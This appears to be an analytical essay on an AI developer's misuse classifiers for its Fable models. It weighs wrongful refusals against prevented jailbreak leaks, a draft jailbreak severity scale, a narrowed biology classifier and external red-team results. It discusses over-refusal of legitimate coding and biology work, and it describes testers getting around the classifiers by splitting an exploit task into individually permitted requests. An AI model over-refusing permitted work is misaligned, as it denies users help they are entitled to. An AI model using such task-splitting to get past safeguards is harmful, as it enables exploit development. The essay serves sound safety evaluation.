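Anthropic's own tests suggest that the bypass exposed very little that other models couldn't already provide. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so an attacker could get the same result from that model unless its own safeguards blocked the request.

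The extended cost formula accounts for attackers who can get the same result elsewhere. Suppose the new classifier flags 1,000 more harmless requests a day and stops ten attackers from using the technique. If none of them has an alternative, the developer accepts 100 wrongful flags for each leak it prevents. If 99% can use a weaker model instead, the figure rises to 10,000. Anthropic did not publish the actual increase in false positives, so the real figure is unknown.

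The extra refusals may have had other benefits. Attackers might have extended the technique to vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find, although Anthropic reports that it exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models. The classifier may also have helped to end the export controls, since Anthropic worked closely with the government on it. Users who had lost access to Fable 5 were better off with a stricter version. But these possible benefits don't show that the classifier prevented any harmful attacks.

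The 99% figure also covers only one known technique, not the variations that attackers might try next. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but this assessment doesn't show how much protection the new classifier added.

We would expect a stricter threshold to increase both detection and false positives, even if the classifier itself were no better. The new classifier could be both better and stricter, but to show this Anthropic would have to compare its detection rate with the old one's at the same false positive rate. Either way, Mercor's tests after the return showed that the loss to users was uneven.

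### Using jailbreak severity to price leaks

When the Amazon report came out, AI companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and combines scores on four axes. The last column of the table shows how each axis could help a developer estimate the harm from leaks.

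| Axis | What it measures | Use in the cost formula |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Harm from each leak, excluding what attackers could get elsewhere |
| Breadth | How many different attacks it works for | Number and harm of possible leaks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack | Number of attackers who could use it |
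| Discoverability | How easily attackers can learn the technique | Number of attackers who will find it |

An evaluator adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it, so adding scores is roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities. A jailbreak with no capability gain automatically gets CJS-0.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

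A developer could use the scale to decide consistently how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent an attack at each level. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the last, and the developer would accept 100 wrongful refusals to prevent one attack with a CJS-1 jailbreak. It should then accept 12,500 to prevent one with a CJS-4 jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't suggest any such numbers, and its scale doesn't measure how many legitimate requests a fix would block.

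By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could produce the same results. That makes it hard to justify a fix that flagged more routine coding, unless the technique could have unlocked something more dangerous. The draft lets evaluators raise a level at their discretion, for example when several jailbreaks are worse in combination, but not lower it, even if the scoring overstates the risk. A developer that based its thresholds on these levels might therefore refuse too many requests.

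### The August biology update

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe the allowed harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for feedback, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer many more everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks.

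Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Despite the overall 85% reduction, the fallback rate for a virologist may have hardly changed.

Anthropic published no detection rate for the new classifier. It wrote only that it had verified the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. That could describe a classifier that catches 99.9% of attacks or one that catches 95% and so misses 50 times as many.

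A classifier that blocks nearly all of a subject will block nearly every plainly worded attack in it, so narrowing the classifier probably let at least a few more attacks through. The update could still be worthwhile. Suppose biology fallbacks had affected 3% of sessions, so the update prevented about 25,500 fallbacks per million sessions. If ten sessions per million were attacks and the detection rate fell by five percentage points, one more attack would succeed in every two million sessions. The update would then prevent about 51,000 fallbacks for each additional successful attack.

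If a fallback is a fifth as bad for a user as a refusal, this is equivalent to avoiding about 10,000 refusals for each leak allowed. Most people would probably accept that if the leaks led only to minor misuse, but not if the typical leak gave someone substantial help with a biological weapon.

Anthropic says the classifier became better at distinguishing harmless from dual-use questions, which would improve the trade-off between detecting attacks and refusing harmless questions. This is plausible, since Anthropic made little attempt to distinguish them in the first version. But Anthropic would need to publish detection rates for both versions to show how much of the reduction in refusals came from better classification and how much from accepting more risk.

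### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The evidence for a better tradeoff curve, with fewer false positives at similar robustness, is stronger for Fable 5.1, which came out in September. For the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic sampled security-related traffic and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5. In a separate test, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model and could go back and try again when a classifier blocked it. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

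However, some of the reduction in refusals came from a policy change that permitted more requests. Fable 5.1 allows everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks searches in compiled programs, where attackers often have to look. If the Amazon researchers were working with source code, by September Anthropic was allowing much of what had led to the suspension in June.

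Anthropic's classifiers flagged all the harmful requests in another test. Once a classifier gets a perfect score, the test can't show whether a later version is better, or whether either version would miss more sophisticated requests.

Anthropic also says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. It doesn't say whether the margin is wider than Fable 5's or only wider than Opus 5's. Refusals can still fall with a wider margin if the policy permits more. In the earlier example, Anthropic wanted to block requests that should score at least 0.7 and set the threshold at 0.5. If it now wants to block only those that should score at least 0.85, it can raise the threshold to 0.6. The margin grows from 0.2 to 0.25, but the system refuses fewer requests.

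External testing also showed that a margin has limits. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and four of these sessions led to a working exploit, each with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results without Fable's help, but it doesn't present this as a test result. If it is right, these leaks did little additional harm.

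Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, five months after the first launch. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that Fable still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and invites organisations in those fields to apply for Mythos through its expanded verification programmes. The company was still relying on vetting, as well as better classifiers, to give these professionals fuller access.
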